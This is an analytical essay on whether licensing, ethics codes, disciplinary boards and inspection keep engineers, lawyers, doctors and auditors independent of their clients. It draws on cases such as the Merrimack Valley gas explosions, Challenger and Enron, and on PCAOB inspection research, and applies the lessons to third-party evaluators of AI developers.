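
### The missing seal in the Merrimack Valley

In one engineering accident, someone may have died because no licensed professional was involved. On 13 September 2018, a crew working for Columbia Gas in Lawrence, Massachusetts, connected a new plastic gas main and shut off the old cast-iron one. The regulators that controlled the neighbourhood's gas pressure measured it through sensing lines, small tubes that were still attached to the old main. As the pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened fully and let high-pressure gas into a low-pressure system. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings in Lawrence and two neighbouring towns. An 18-year-old man died when a chimney fell on the vehicle he was in, and 22 people were taken to hospital.

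The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates pipeline accidents, found that the field engineer who drew up the plans was unlicensed, had not checked the drawings of the sensing lines, and knew little about what would happen if the lines stopped working. Massachusetts normally required a licensed engineer's seal on plans that affected public safety, but it exempted public utilities. In *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), NTSB concluded that a review by every department, together with a professional engineer's seal, "would likely have identified" the omission. It urged Massachusetts to end the exemption, and within seven weeks the governor signed a law requiring the seal on risky gas work.

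The NTSB's final report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts* (2019), recommended that the 34 states with similar exemptions remove them for gas projects. But some facts in the report weaken the case for licensing itself. Two licensed engineers at Columbia Gas's parent company had to review the project and sign off on it. Neither was in "responsible charge" (personal control over the engineering decisions), and no rule required either of them to stamp the plans. The company's construction leader in Lawrence knew that the sensing lines had to be moved, and he emailed the department that maintained the pressure regulators between the first and second reviews of the plans. He signed all three reviews without objecting, and that department took part in none of them. The NTSB identified weak engineering management as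 the probable cause.

So the company had licensed engineers and at least one employee who knew about the danger, but no qualified person had to answer personally for the whole plan. Requiring an engineer's seal would have made someone answerable, although a hurried engineer might have stamped the drawings without asking about sensing lines. APGA (2019), the association of publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve such drawings but disputed that a licence is the only way to prove that knowledge. Even NSPE, the society of licensed engineers that has campaigned for years against exemptions, does not expect licensing to prevent every accident.

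A similar seal on an AI developer's safety case would be meaningful only if the evaluator controlled the examination behind it. Under Transluce's pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access. An evaluator in that position could honestly vouch for the tests that were run, but not for the safety of the system.

### Cheating on the ethics exam

The plans in Lawrence failed mainly because of a lack of skill and organisation, and nobody seems to have pressed the engineer to leave anything out. At the large audit firms, the problem has been dishonesty, including cheating on exams.

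In most American states, future accountants must pass an ethics exam to get their licence and take further courses and tests to keep it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ernst & Young LLP* (2022) found that 49 of the firm's audit professionals had sent or received answer keys to the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021. Hundreds more had cheated on the later courses, some of which were also about ethics. Earlier, from 2012 to 2015, more than 200 had exploited a software flaw that could let someone pass after answering one question correctly. The firm disciplined people and issued repeated warnings. In June 2019 its US chair wrote to all American staff about a rival, KPMG, which had just been fined $50 million for misconduct that included cheating on internal exams. Even after that message, 91 of the firm's auditors asked for, used or shared answer keys.

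EY also misled its regulator, the SEC. In the same week, the SEC asked EY about complaints of cheating, and EY's answer implied that it had no current problem. The day before EY replied, an employee had reported a colleague for emailing exam answers. Senior lawyers and managers learned of the tip and the investigation that followed, but the firm never corrected its answer. EY admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, which the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022) describes as the largest penalty the agency had ever imposed on an audit firm.

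Auditors cheated on exams at several firms and in more than one country. The PCAOB, which inspects and disciplines audit firms, sanctioned nine for exam cheating between 2021 and April 2024, according to WTTL's *PCAOB Auditor Cheating Reflects Inappropriate Tone at the Top*. The PCAOB (2024) fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million for widespread answer sharing over five years and for misinforming investigators, and barred its former head of assurance. A year later the PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte and PwC $3 million each and EY's $2.5 million. At each of the three, hundreds of people, including partners, had shared answers or received them without reporting it. Some of the tests covered professional independence and integrity. Deloitte's chief quality officer in the Netherlands resigned after it emerged that he had received answers shortly before a mandatory test, according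 to Accountancy Age's *Big Four firms fined over exam cheating scandal* (2025).

None of these findings links the cheating to a faulty audit, and someone who copies answers on a compulsory course might still refuse to approve false accounts. Many at EY blamed their workload, and others had failed the tests repeatedly. Those repeated failures also matter for competence, because they mean some people kept their licences without the knowledge the tests were meant to check. The silence of colleagues who did not cheat is more troubling for independence. EY's code required them to report what they knew, but a significant number did not. Many told the firm's investigators that they had not realised sharing answers was cheating, or that they had not wanted to get colleagues into trouble. An AI evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff would have similar reasons to stay silent, and passing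 an ethics exam would not remove those reasons.

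## Do codes of ethics lead professionals to contradict their clients?

A defender of professional codes might call the silence at EY a poor test, because EY wrote its own code and that code bound nobody outside the firm. A code shared by a whole profession would also bind anyone a client tried to hire instead.

### How a code could protect a dissenter

The philosopher Michael Davis argued in *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991) that a code of ethics is an agreement among professionals that makes it easier for each of them to behave well. An engineer who objects to an unsafe design purely on grounds of conscience is in a weak position, because the client can hire someone less scrupulous. The objector then loses the work, and the design goes ahead anyway. If engineers have agreed to turn such work down, the objector can say that no decent engineer would do it and can expect colleagues to refuse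 it too.

How well this works depends on how many practitioners keep to the agreement. Suppose each would refuse an improper request with probability r, and that they decide independently. A client who can ask n of them will find nobody willing with probability

rⁿ.

If nine in ten practitioners would refuse a client's request, the client has a 10 per cent chance of getting a yes by asking one of them and about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one yes by asking ten. If 99 in 100 would refuse, asking ten works only about 10 per cent of the time. A frontier developer has few AI evaluators to choose from, so when it needs one of them to agree, it is less likely to find one who will.

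The legal scholar Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, applies the argument to the engineers who build AI systems. Sharma wants them to need a licence and to follow a code that engineers write and a professional board enforces. They could then use the code as "a shield" when managers demand that they build faster than the standards allow. Hospital administrators can't make budget cuts that would force doctors into malpractice, and Sharma thinks AI companies likewise shouldn't set schedules that would force engineers to break their standards. A company that did so would also expose itself to lawsuits. In a later law review article, Sharma (2025) blames AI's harms on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or "are told not to", though a code could shield only the second group. Jacob Turner, a barrister, and Tristan Goodman, who works on AI policy, made a similar case in the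 Law Gazette, noting that the legal profession encourages even its most junior members to question their superiors.

Critics say that AI has no settled standards to put in such a code. Sharma replies that professions usually start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them over time. This is a fair answer for people who build systems, since a board could start by requiring them to check training data for privacy violations. It is less convincing for evaluators. A crude rule would help an evaluator refuse a developer's request to delete a failed test, but it would not help one decide whether ambiguous results show that a model is dangerous. The UK's planned code of ethics for AI assurance will have the same problem. Builders also have more power than evaluators when they refuse, because the product depends on their work.

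### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber, so that the rings would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape. The forecast for the night was below freezing, and the coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (about 12°C), when hot gas had got past a seal.

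Roger Boisjoly, the company's specialist on the seals, had warned his managers six months earlier that they could lose a flight. On the conference call, he and his colleagues explained the danger, and Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, presented their written recommendation not to launch below 53°F. NASA officials objected that the data were inconclusive. Their objection had some merit, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch in warm weather.

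Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and another engineer made their case again, and then Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", in the words of the engineering magazine Create. Lund changed his mind, and the company told NASA to go ahead. NASA wanted the go-ahead in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign, so a vice president in Utah did. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

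Engineering societies' codes already required their members to put public safety first. The engineers did contradict their client, both in writing and in direct discussion, whether or not the codes were the reason, but their objections did not prevail. Davis thought Lund should have refused Mason's request, because an engineer who decides as a manager abandons the duty the code exists to protect. But the company could overrule Lund or replace him, and after one person refused to sign, it needed to ask only one more.

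Writers on the accident disagree about why Thiokol changed its advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly agreed, and wrote of "intense customer intimidation" in an essay quoted by GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. The Commission also found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the engineers' objections, and would very probably have postponed if they had. On this reading, the engineers needed protection from their managers and a way to reach those officials directly.

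The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of archival research and interviews with participants. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA had seen damaged O-rings on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and signed off on the next launch. Each approval then became the baseline for judging later damage, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the engineers' advice contradicted several years of their own formal judgments, and they could not back it with the numbers that everyone on the call, including them, expected from an engineering argument. Vaughan thought the managers followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre that ran the booster programme, also questions the Commission's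 emphasis on bad communication.

If Vaughan is right, a code would have been little use for most of the period when it mattered, because nobody thought they were violating it. AI evaluators could drift in the same way. They could easily pass a model that does slightly worse on a safety test than its predecessor, because the predecessor caused no known harm, and then use the new model as the standard for the next one.

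### The repair of the Citicorp tower

For years, engineering teachers paired Challenger with a happier story about William LeMessurier, the structural engineer of the 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan. The tower opened in 1977 and stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, after a student asked about the design, LeMessurier rechecked how it would behave in winds that struck a corner and calculated that they raised the strain on some braces by 40 per cent. The builders had also bolted the joints instead of welding them, with his firm's approval, which made the joints much weaker than he had assumed. He concluded that the kind of storm New York could expect every 16 years might bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that damped its swaying.

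By his own account, LeMessurier considered keeping quiet and even considered suicide. Instead he told the architect, the insurers and the bank, although he expected the news to ruin him. Welders strengthened the joints at night over the next few months. His insurers did not ruin him, and after Joe Morgenstern told the story in the New Yorker in 1995, LeMessurier became a model of professional honesty.

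Later writers have been less impressed. The architect Eugene Kremer pointed out that LeMessurier, the bank and city officials misled the public about the repairs while people went on working in and living near a building that its own engineer thought might fall. Other engineers could not learn from the mistake for 17 years. Students who helped discover the flaw also received little credit. Diane Hartley, who had questioned the wind calculations in an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, learned of the repairs long afterwards. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have since found that the corner winds were less dangerous to the tower than LeMessurier believed.

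LeMessurier's honesty with the bank still took courage, whatever the true size of the danger. But he was confessing his own mistake, and the bank had every reason to want to hear about it, since it owned the tower and would have been liable for a collapse. Boisjoly's client, by contrast, wanted to launch. Both men's codes would have imposed much the same duty, so the code is unlikely to explain why one of them prevailed. And when LeMessurier's duty to the public conflicted with the bank's wish for discretion, he went along with the bank.

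### How clients capture their advisers

Both engineers recognised a problem and spoke up, but usually nobody sees a conflict. In a study of four large Chicago law firms published in 1985, the sociologist Robert Nelson asked lawyers whether they had ever refused work because it went against their personal values. Only about one in six had. This could mean that big firms' clients seldom ask for anything objectionable, or that their lawyers seldom object. Nelson leaned towards the second explanation, because the lawyers' opinions on matters that affected their clients were generally close to the clients' own. Lawyers who agree with their clients don't need a code to protect them when they object.

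Sociologists call the extreme case client capture. In *The Changing Landscape of Corporate Legal Practice*, Dinovitzer, Gunz and Gunz (2015) define it as a client having so much economic power that it takes over the professional's independent decision-making. They describe two older views of how likely this is in a large firm. Erwin Smigel argued in 1964 that lawyers who share professional values and work side by side can help one another resist improper demands. John Heinz and Edward Laumann found in 1982 that lawyers for big businesses had less autonomy than those who served individuals, because business clients had more power.

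Dinovitzer and colleagues interviewed 106 commercial lawyers in Toronto, Montreal, Calgary and Vancouver and concluded that both views were too simple. Some lawyers were much more independent than others, even in similar firms. Pressure on all of them had grown, because partners no longer had jobs for life and a partner who moved to another firm might take clients along. A partner's career could therefore depend on one client even when the firm's finances did not. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could have survived without Enron's fees, but David Duncan, the partner who ran the Enron audit, owed his success to that client.

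The same could happen at a large consultancy that evaluates AI. A developer's contract might make up a tiny share of the firm's revenue but most of what one partner brings in. Rules that measure only the firm's dependence on a client would miss the partner's.

In *Unpacking client capture*, Gunz, Gunz and Dinovitzer (2014) used the same interviews to distinguish four forms of capture. They found that some of the client's influence reached lawyers indirectly, such as through the colleague who manages the relationship with the client. A junior lawyer may never meet the client's executives but still learns quickly which advice that colleague would rather not deliver. In earlier research, Gunz and Gunz gave imaginary ethical dilemmas to lawyers employed inside companies. Unlike Lund, these lawyers were not told to think like managers, but the more they took part in the company's strategy and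 identified with its management, the more likely they were to answer as a manager would.

Captured professionals can still obey the letter of their rules. Enron wanted to move debts off its balance sheet, and an accounting standard let it do so only if lawyers could give a "true sale" opinion. According to Dinovitzer and colleagues, Enron's law firms knew this but agreed to supply a "true issuance" opinion instead. An evaluator could similarly help a developer by accurately answering a narrow question when a wider one matters. Dinovitzer and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to understand good conduct should stop looking mainly at codes and formal systems.

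*'Gorilla exceptions' and the ethically apathetic corporate lawyer* (Steven Vaughan and Oakley, 2016) draws on interviews with 57 corporate finance lawyers at global firms in London. Many took their clients' deals at face value, saw themselves as technicians and avoided "pushing" ethics. They relied partly on assumptions about what sort of client a large firm would accept, so each lawyer trusted that someone else had already asked the awkward questions. Younger lawyers seem to want more room to object. In a poll that Legal Futures reports, nearly two thirds said employers should let them turn down work on ethical grounds, and 18 per cent said theirs did.

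A code can be more useful when lawyers see a client's demand as a threat to all of them. Large companies now impose their own written terms on the law firms they hire, and some of these terms limit which other clients a firm may take on. According to Green and Wald's *Outside Counsel Guidelines*, the organised bar maintains that its rules of conduct should stop lawyers from accepting such terms. This is an example of the agreement among practitioners that Davis describes, though the lawyers are also protecting their own future business.

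### Reminding auditors of their profession

If identifying with a client makes professionals more lenient, perhaps a reminder of their profession can correct it. Tim Bauer tested this on experienced auditors in his doctoral research, as Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, describes. In the first of two experiments, the auditors had to make a judgment on ambiguous evidence. Bauer varied how strongly they identified with the client, and whether the materials brought their professional identity to the front of their minds. This gave him four groups to compare. If A is a group's average agreement with the client, the results were

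without the reminder: A(strong client identity) − A(weak client identity) > 0

with the reminder: no detectable difference.

So the reminder seems to have cancelled the client's influence. Bauer also measured how strongly each auditor identified with the profession. Auditors who identified with it more strongly did not agree with the client any less, even when they got the reminder, which is less encouraging for codes. Years of absorbing a profession's values may have little effect on a decision unless something reminds the professional of those values. In the second experiment the evidence was clear-cut, and Bauer could not tell whether identifying with the client made any difference.

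The journal version, *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015), adds that auditors can start to identify with a client very quickly, so a short engagement doesn't guarantee distance. That matters for a six-week pilot like Transluce's at OpenAI. Regular calls with colleagues outside the client's office might remind evaluators of their professional identity, though nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The auditors in these experiments also didn't risk losing a real fee or friendship.

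Employees may respond similarly. *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* (Burt and Libby, 2021) describes an experiment with internal auditors, who examine the company that employs them. Reminding auditors of their profession led those who identified strongly with their company to rate weaknesses in its controls as more severe.

Auditors' responses also depend on the kind of pressure they face. *Auditors Dilemma*, from the Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which some auditors heard client managers ask them to consider their corrections to the accounts in light of merger talks. Others heard the managers ask them outright to drop any further corrections, and link the auditor's future engagement to the merger's success. Pressure made auditors propose smaller corrections, until it felt too intense and they pushed back. A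 code is probably easiest to invoke against an open threat, which is also the kind of pressure auditors seem most ready to resist without its help.

Criticising a client once may even make a professional more lenient with that client afterwards. Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting* that auditors accepted more aggressive accounting from a client after reporting a serious weakness in its financial controls. They attribute this to moral licensing (a psychological effect unrelated to occupational licences), in which people who have just done something good feel freer to relax their standards. If evaluators behave the same way, a code that required them to publish at least one criticism per report could make them more lenient about everything else.

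### When reporting is compulsory

Most of these lawyers and auditors could use their discretion. Doctors have less, at least on paper, when a colleague is too drunk, ill or incompetent to practise safely. The AMA's code calls reporting such a colleague an ethical obligation, and many states require it by law. For *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues surveyed 1,891 American doctors. Only 64 per cent completely agreed that doctors should report every such colleague. In the previous three years, 17 per cent had known of an impaired or incompetent colleague where they worked, and 67 per cent of those doctors had reported the most recent case.

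About a third of the surveyed doctors who knew of someone they should have reported did not do so, and the true share may be higher because the figure relies on doctors admitting it. Edward Langston, an AMA trustee, took comfort in a lower figure, telling American Medical News (2010) that just 5 per cent of all the doctors surveyed had failed to report someone they should have. That figure is lower because most of the other 95 per cent had nobody to report.

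About three quarters of doctors in hospitals and medical schools who knew of an impaired or incompetent colleague reported it, compared with 44 per cent in practices of one or two doctors. Hospitals have a department to report to, while a doctor in a small practice may depend on the colleague for referrals or half the rent. The survey cannot separate these explanations. Graduates of foreign medical schools were less likely to report than graduates of American schools (45 per cent against 73), possibly because they felt less secure. Doctors who stayed silent most often said that someone else was dealing with the problem, that nothing would come of a report, or that they feared retribution.

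These doctors were reporting colleagues, but American auditors have had a legal duty to report clients since 1996, under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who comes across a likely illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure the board knows. The auditor must also report formally to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, senior management has not corrected it, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from a standard audit report as a result. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by the end of the next business day, even after resigning.

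Very few of these reports reach the SEC. Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 29 in more than seven years (*Securities Exchange Act*, 2003). John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter that the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats published. They have hardly improved since. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) puts the average over 29 years at about five a year. For comparison, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in one year shortly before the 2003 count. Nearly a quarter of them involved accounting or auditing, though most of those would not have met all the conditions for a report.

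The accountants' national body told GAO that the most likely reason for the low number of reports is that companies usually fix problems once an auditor raises them. The SEC also thinks the duty to report gives auditors leverage over management. If so, much of the law's benefit comes from problems that are fixed before anyone has to file a report, and the number of reports understates its value. But some auditors did keep quiet when they should have reported. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for failing to report and settled six, most of which ended in suspensions. GAO's first review, *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), noted that auditors and companies had filed six reports and that the SEC had found seven more cases that might have required one. The SEC later cleared four of those seven cases.

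Frauds that companies did not quietly correct offer another way to judge the duty. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004, nearly all of that time with Section 10A in force. No single group exposed more than a fifth of them. An earlier draft by Dyck and colleagues gives the following shares:

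| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| SEC | 6% |

Auditors had a licence, a code, a legal duty to report and access to the books, but they exposed no more of these frauds than journalists, who had none of those things. The figures exclude frauds that auditors stopped privately. They also cannot show whether auditors missed the other frauds or found them and kept quiet, and DeAngelo's definition of audit quality includes both finding a problem and reporting it.

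Dyck and colleagues found that auditors seemed to gain little from exposing a client, and employees often lost by it. The clear exceptions were journalists who broke a big story and employees who could bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a person who exposes fraud against the government receives part of the money it recovers. These rewards brought more frauds to light without increasing the number of frivolous suits. After Congress tightened the law with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the share of frauds discovered by people and bodies with an official duty to look for them, including auditors, rose from 35 per cent to slightly more than half. The Act changed several things at once, including penalties, the supervision of auditors and the services they could sell to clients, so the rise cannot be credited to any one of them.

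## Do disciplinary bodies punish professionals who give way to clients?

Giving way to a client puts a professional's licence at risk only if someone takes licences away for it. In most licensed professions, a disciplinary body, such as a board or regulator, can investigate, fine, suspend or expel practitioners. These bodies regularly act against practitioners who steal from clients, abuse drugs or commit crimes, but deference to a client is much harder for them to detect.

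### From complaint to sanction

In a typical American state, a case begins when someone complains to the licensing board. The board's staff drop complaints that are too weak or outside its powers. An investigator gathers records and interviews witnesses for the rest. If the evidence looks strong enough, the board's lawyers bring charges. Many practitioners then settle by accepting a penalty, and the others get a hearing. The board can reprimand a practitioner, put them on probation with conditions, or suspend or revoke their licence. The practitioner can ask a court to review the board's decision.

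Cases of deference seldom lead to a complaint. A patient whose surgeon operated on the wrong knee has every reason to complain, but a company whose auditor accepted a flattering valuation does not. Investors might well object, but they can't see the auditor's working papers and may learn of the problem only when the company collapses. The auditor's colleagues are better placed to notice, but they may keep quiet, as many doctors do about unfit colleagues.

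Clients have a reason to complain about examiners who are too harsh. A frontier developer that disliked an AI evaluator's report would have the documents and lawyers to accuse the evaluator of careless methods or a breach of confidence. A board that relied on complaints would therefore probably hear more about harsh evaluators than lenient ones.

### Boards run by the profession

American licensing boards have a poor record of disciplining professionals, even where victims can complain. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, attended board meetings and drew on hundreds of hours of interviews with board members and applicants. In *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from the book, she writes that the country has more than 1,500 licensing boards, staffed mainly by volunteers from the industries they regulate. She found that boards protected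 insiders from competition and overlooked unethical behaviour, and that the boards willing to discipline people lacked the money to investigate. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, boards make little effort to discover misconduct and often protect the careers of "manifestly dangerous and incompetent providers".

Medical boards rarely impose serious penalties. Public Citizen, a consumer group, calculated that between 2019 and 2021 even the most active state board took fewer than two serious actions a year for every thousand doctors. In a survey by DesRoches and colleagues, 17 per cent of doctors said they had recently known of an unfit colleague at work. Several doctors may have had the same colleague in mind, and some cases needed treatment more than punishment, but the gap between the two rates is still wide.

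One likely reason is that board members judge people like themselves. In *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, Allensworth and Gallagher call professional discipline a "giant unexplained exception" in American law. Judges and juries decide most other accusations, but members of the accused's own profession make the final decision in disciplinary cases. A board member who spent a decade earning the same licence may find it easier to imagine a colleague's ruined career than harm to a future patient. In the UK, by contrast, the most serious cases against doctors go to a tribunal that is separate from their regulator and includes lay members.

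Boards can act much more energetically when outsiders threaten their members' income. In the 2000s, beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks in North Carolina began to whiten teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth whiteners and others to stop, and the whiteners left the market.

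The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the board of suppressing competition. The board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. The majority held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises its decisions.

The ruling makes it riskier for a board to exclude competitors, but it doesn't address a board's leniency toward its own members. If established evaluators ran a board for AI evaluation, it might pursue unlicensed newcomers and still ignore members who had given way to a developer.

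### Enron's licensed and reviewed auditors

American accountants were subject to checks besides complaints. They held state licences, and the large audit firms reviewed one another's work every three years under a programme that the profession ran. No major firm had failed a review in about 25 years.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep such an aggressive client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a partner in the firm's central group of accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, but the team in Houston overruled him. In March, after Enron complained about Bass, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

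That autumn Enron admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. A month later Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, which Deloitte conducted. Reviewers from a rival firm had little reason to be harsh, since Andersen or another competitor would later review their own firm.

Andersen lost its business because its staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, not because it had approved Enron's accounts. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then little of the firm was left. The SEC did not settle its case against David Duncan, who ran the Enron audit, until 2008.

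Earlier discipline had been too mild to deter a firm of Andersen's size. In June 2001 the SEC fined it $7 million over its audits of another client, Waste Management. The fine was a record for an audit firm, but it equaled only about seven weeks of fees from Enron, which had paid Andersen $52 million the year before.

### Opening the files without a complaint

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ended the profession's control over the supervision of public companies' auditors and created the PCAOB. Exactly two of the PCAOB's five board members must be or have been certified public accountants. Public companies and brokers, not audit firms, fund it. It can fine firms and bar individuals, but its most important power is to inspect finished audits without waiting for a complaint.

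The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 audits. Inspectors chose 48 because of particular risks and 12 at random, and a team studying selected topics chose the other four. In three of the 64, they concluded that Deloitte had issued its opinion without enough evidence. At one consumer goods company, for example, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record some of the revenue.

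This method would catch an auditor who skipped a test to save a client trouble, but it is less likely to catch one who ran the test, got an ambiguous result and argued persuasively for the reading the client preferred. Inspectors also look for breaches of the independence rules, but the breaches they found most often at Deloitte concerned matters like unpaid fees and financial or employment ties. Such ties may tempt an auditor to be lenient, but they do not show that the auditor gave way.

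A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often cannot tell whether they were, because they have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but no direct access to its managers or books. In 2025 they reviewed 312 audits by the six largest firms, and only one review led a company to correct its published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The centre represents audit firms and has an interest in playing down deficiencies, but the distinction between a deficient audit and wrong accounts is fair.

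Some of what inspectors find stays secret. Public reports identify companies by letter, and the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months, or permanently if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) expanded two earlier reports because the problems remained. The chance to keep criticisms secret gives firms a reason to fix problems, but investors don't know about a weakness while it lasts.

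An inspector of AI evaluators, such as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, would have the same trouble if it saw only the evaluator's file, because the file would lack anything the developer had withheld from the evaluator. The inspector would need its own access to the model and the developer's staff.

### Whether inspection changed what auditors reported

Good evidence on inspection is hard to get from American companies, because the law that subjected all their auditors to inspection also changed much else. Foreign companies listed in the United States offer a better comparison. The PCAOB must inspect their auditors too, but some governments, including China's for many years, kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not.

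He looked at two kinds of adverse finding. In a going-concern opinion, the auditor warns of substantial doubt that the company can survive the next year. A material weakness is a flaw in financial controls serious enough to let a major error through. Companies dislike both, and a going-concern warning can scare off lenders and make the company's position worse.

Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses than auditors who were not, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Both groups worked under the same American rules, but the PCAOB could check the work of only one. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the groups before inspections began. The improvement appeared both in countries with their own audit regulator and in countries without one, so local regulators are unlikely to explain it. The 2013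 conference paper *Blind Spots*, which uses the same design, describes PCAOB access as akin to the threat of inspection.

Governments that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse, and some of those differences could have started to matter only later. Going-concern opinions are also an uncertain sign of good auditing. Aobdia, who had data on individual inspected audits, found that audits with such a warning were more likely to have serious deficiencies. He suggests that auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer, which protects them if the company fails and makes them feel less need to do the rest of the work properly. Neither the extra material weaknesses that Lamoreaux found nor the reduction in earnings manipulation has this problem.

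Being inspected seems to improve auditors' work more than the threat of inspection alone. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work in 55 countries for companies not listed in the United States. The quality of these audits improved after an auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of knowing that one might come. The PCAOB had no mandate over these audits, so fear that it would open a particular file cannot easily explain the improvement. The auditors had probably changed their methods for all their clients.

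Investors in the United States seem to have noticed the change. PCAOB oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used these differences and found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news after oversight began, as they would if investors trusted the figures more. However, this is evidence about trust, and investors could be wrong about the auditors.

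Together, these studies show that examiners who already had a licence reported more unwelcome findings when an outsider could read their work. This is stronger evidence for inspection than the earlier comparisons provide for exams or codes.

### The inspection results of 2025

Recent results look like a success for the PCAOB. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

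| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms (the Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer public clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four's rate had risen from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8 per cent is a large improvement. EY improved the most, from 37 per cent in 2023 to 5 per cent in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that EY called this a "direct result" of investing $1 billion in technology and staff.

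In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. He suspects that either the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Firms can challenge a draft report before publication. The board approved the four reports over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last, whereas the year before it had dated all four on the same day. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and neither body has confirmed that they stayed out of any decision about the firm.

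Kramer admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. Some of the improvement was visible before the present chair arrived in February 2026. In 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, told Thomson Reuters that the large firms' deficiency rates were certain to fall again. Smaller American firms with much less political influence also improved sharply. That is hard to explain as a favour to the Big Four, but gentler inspections of every firm would produce the same pattern. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because its inspectors choose different audits and topics each time.

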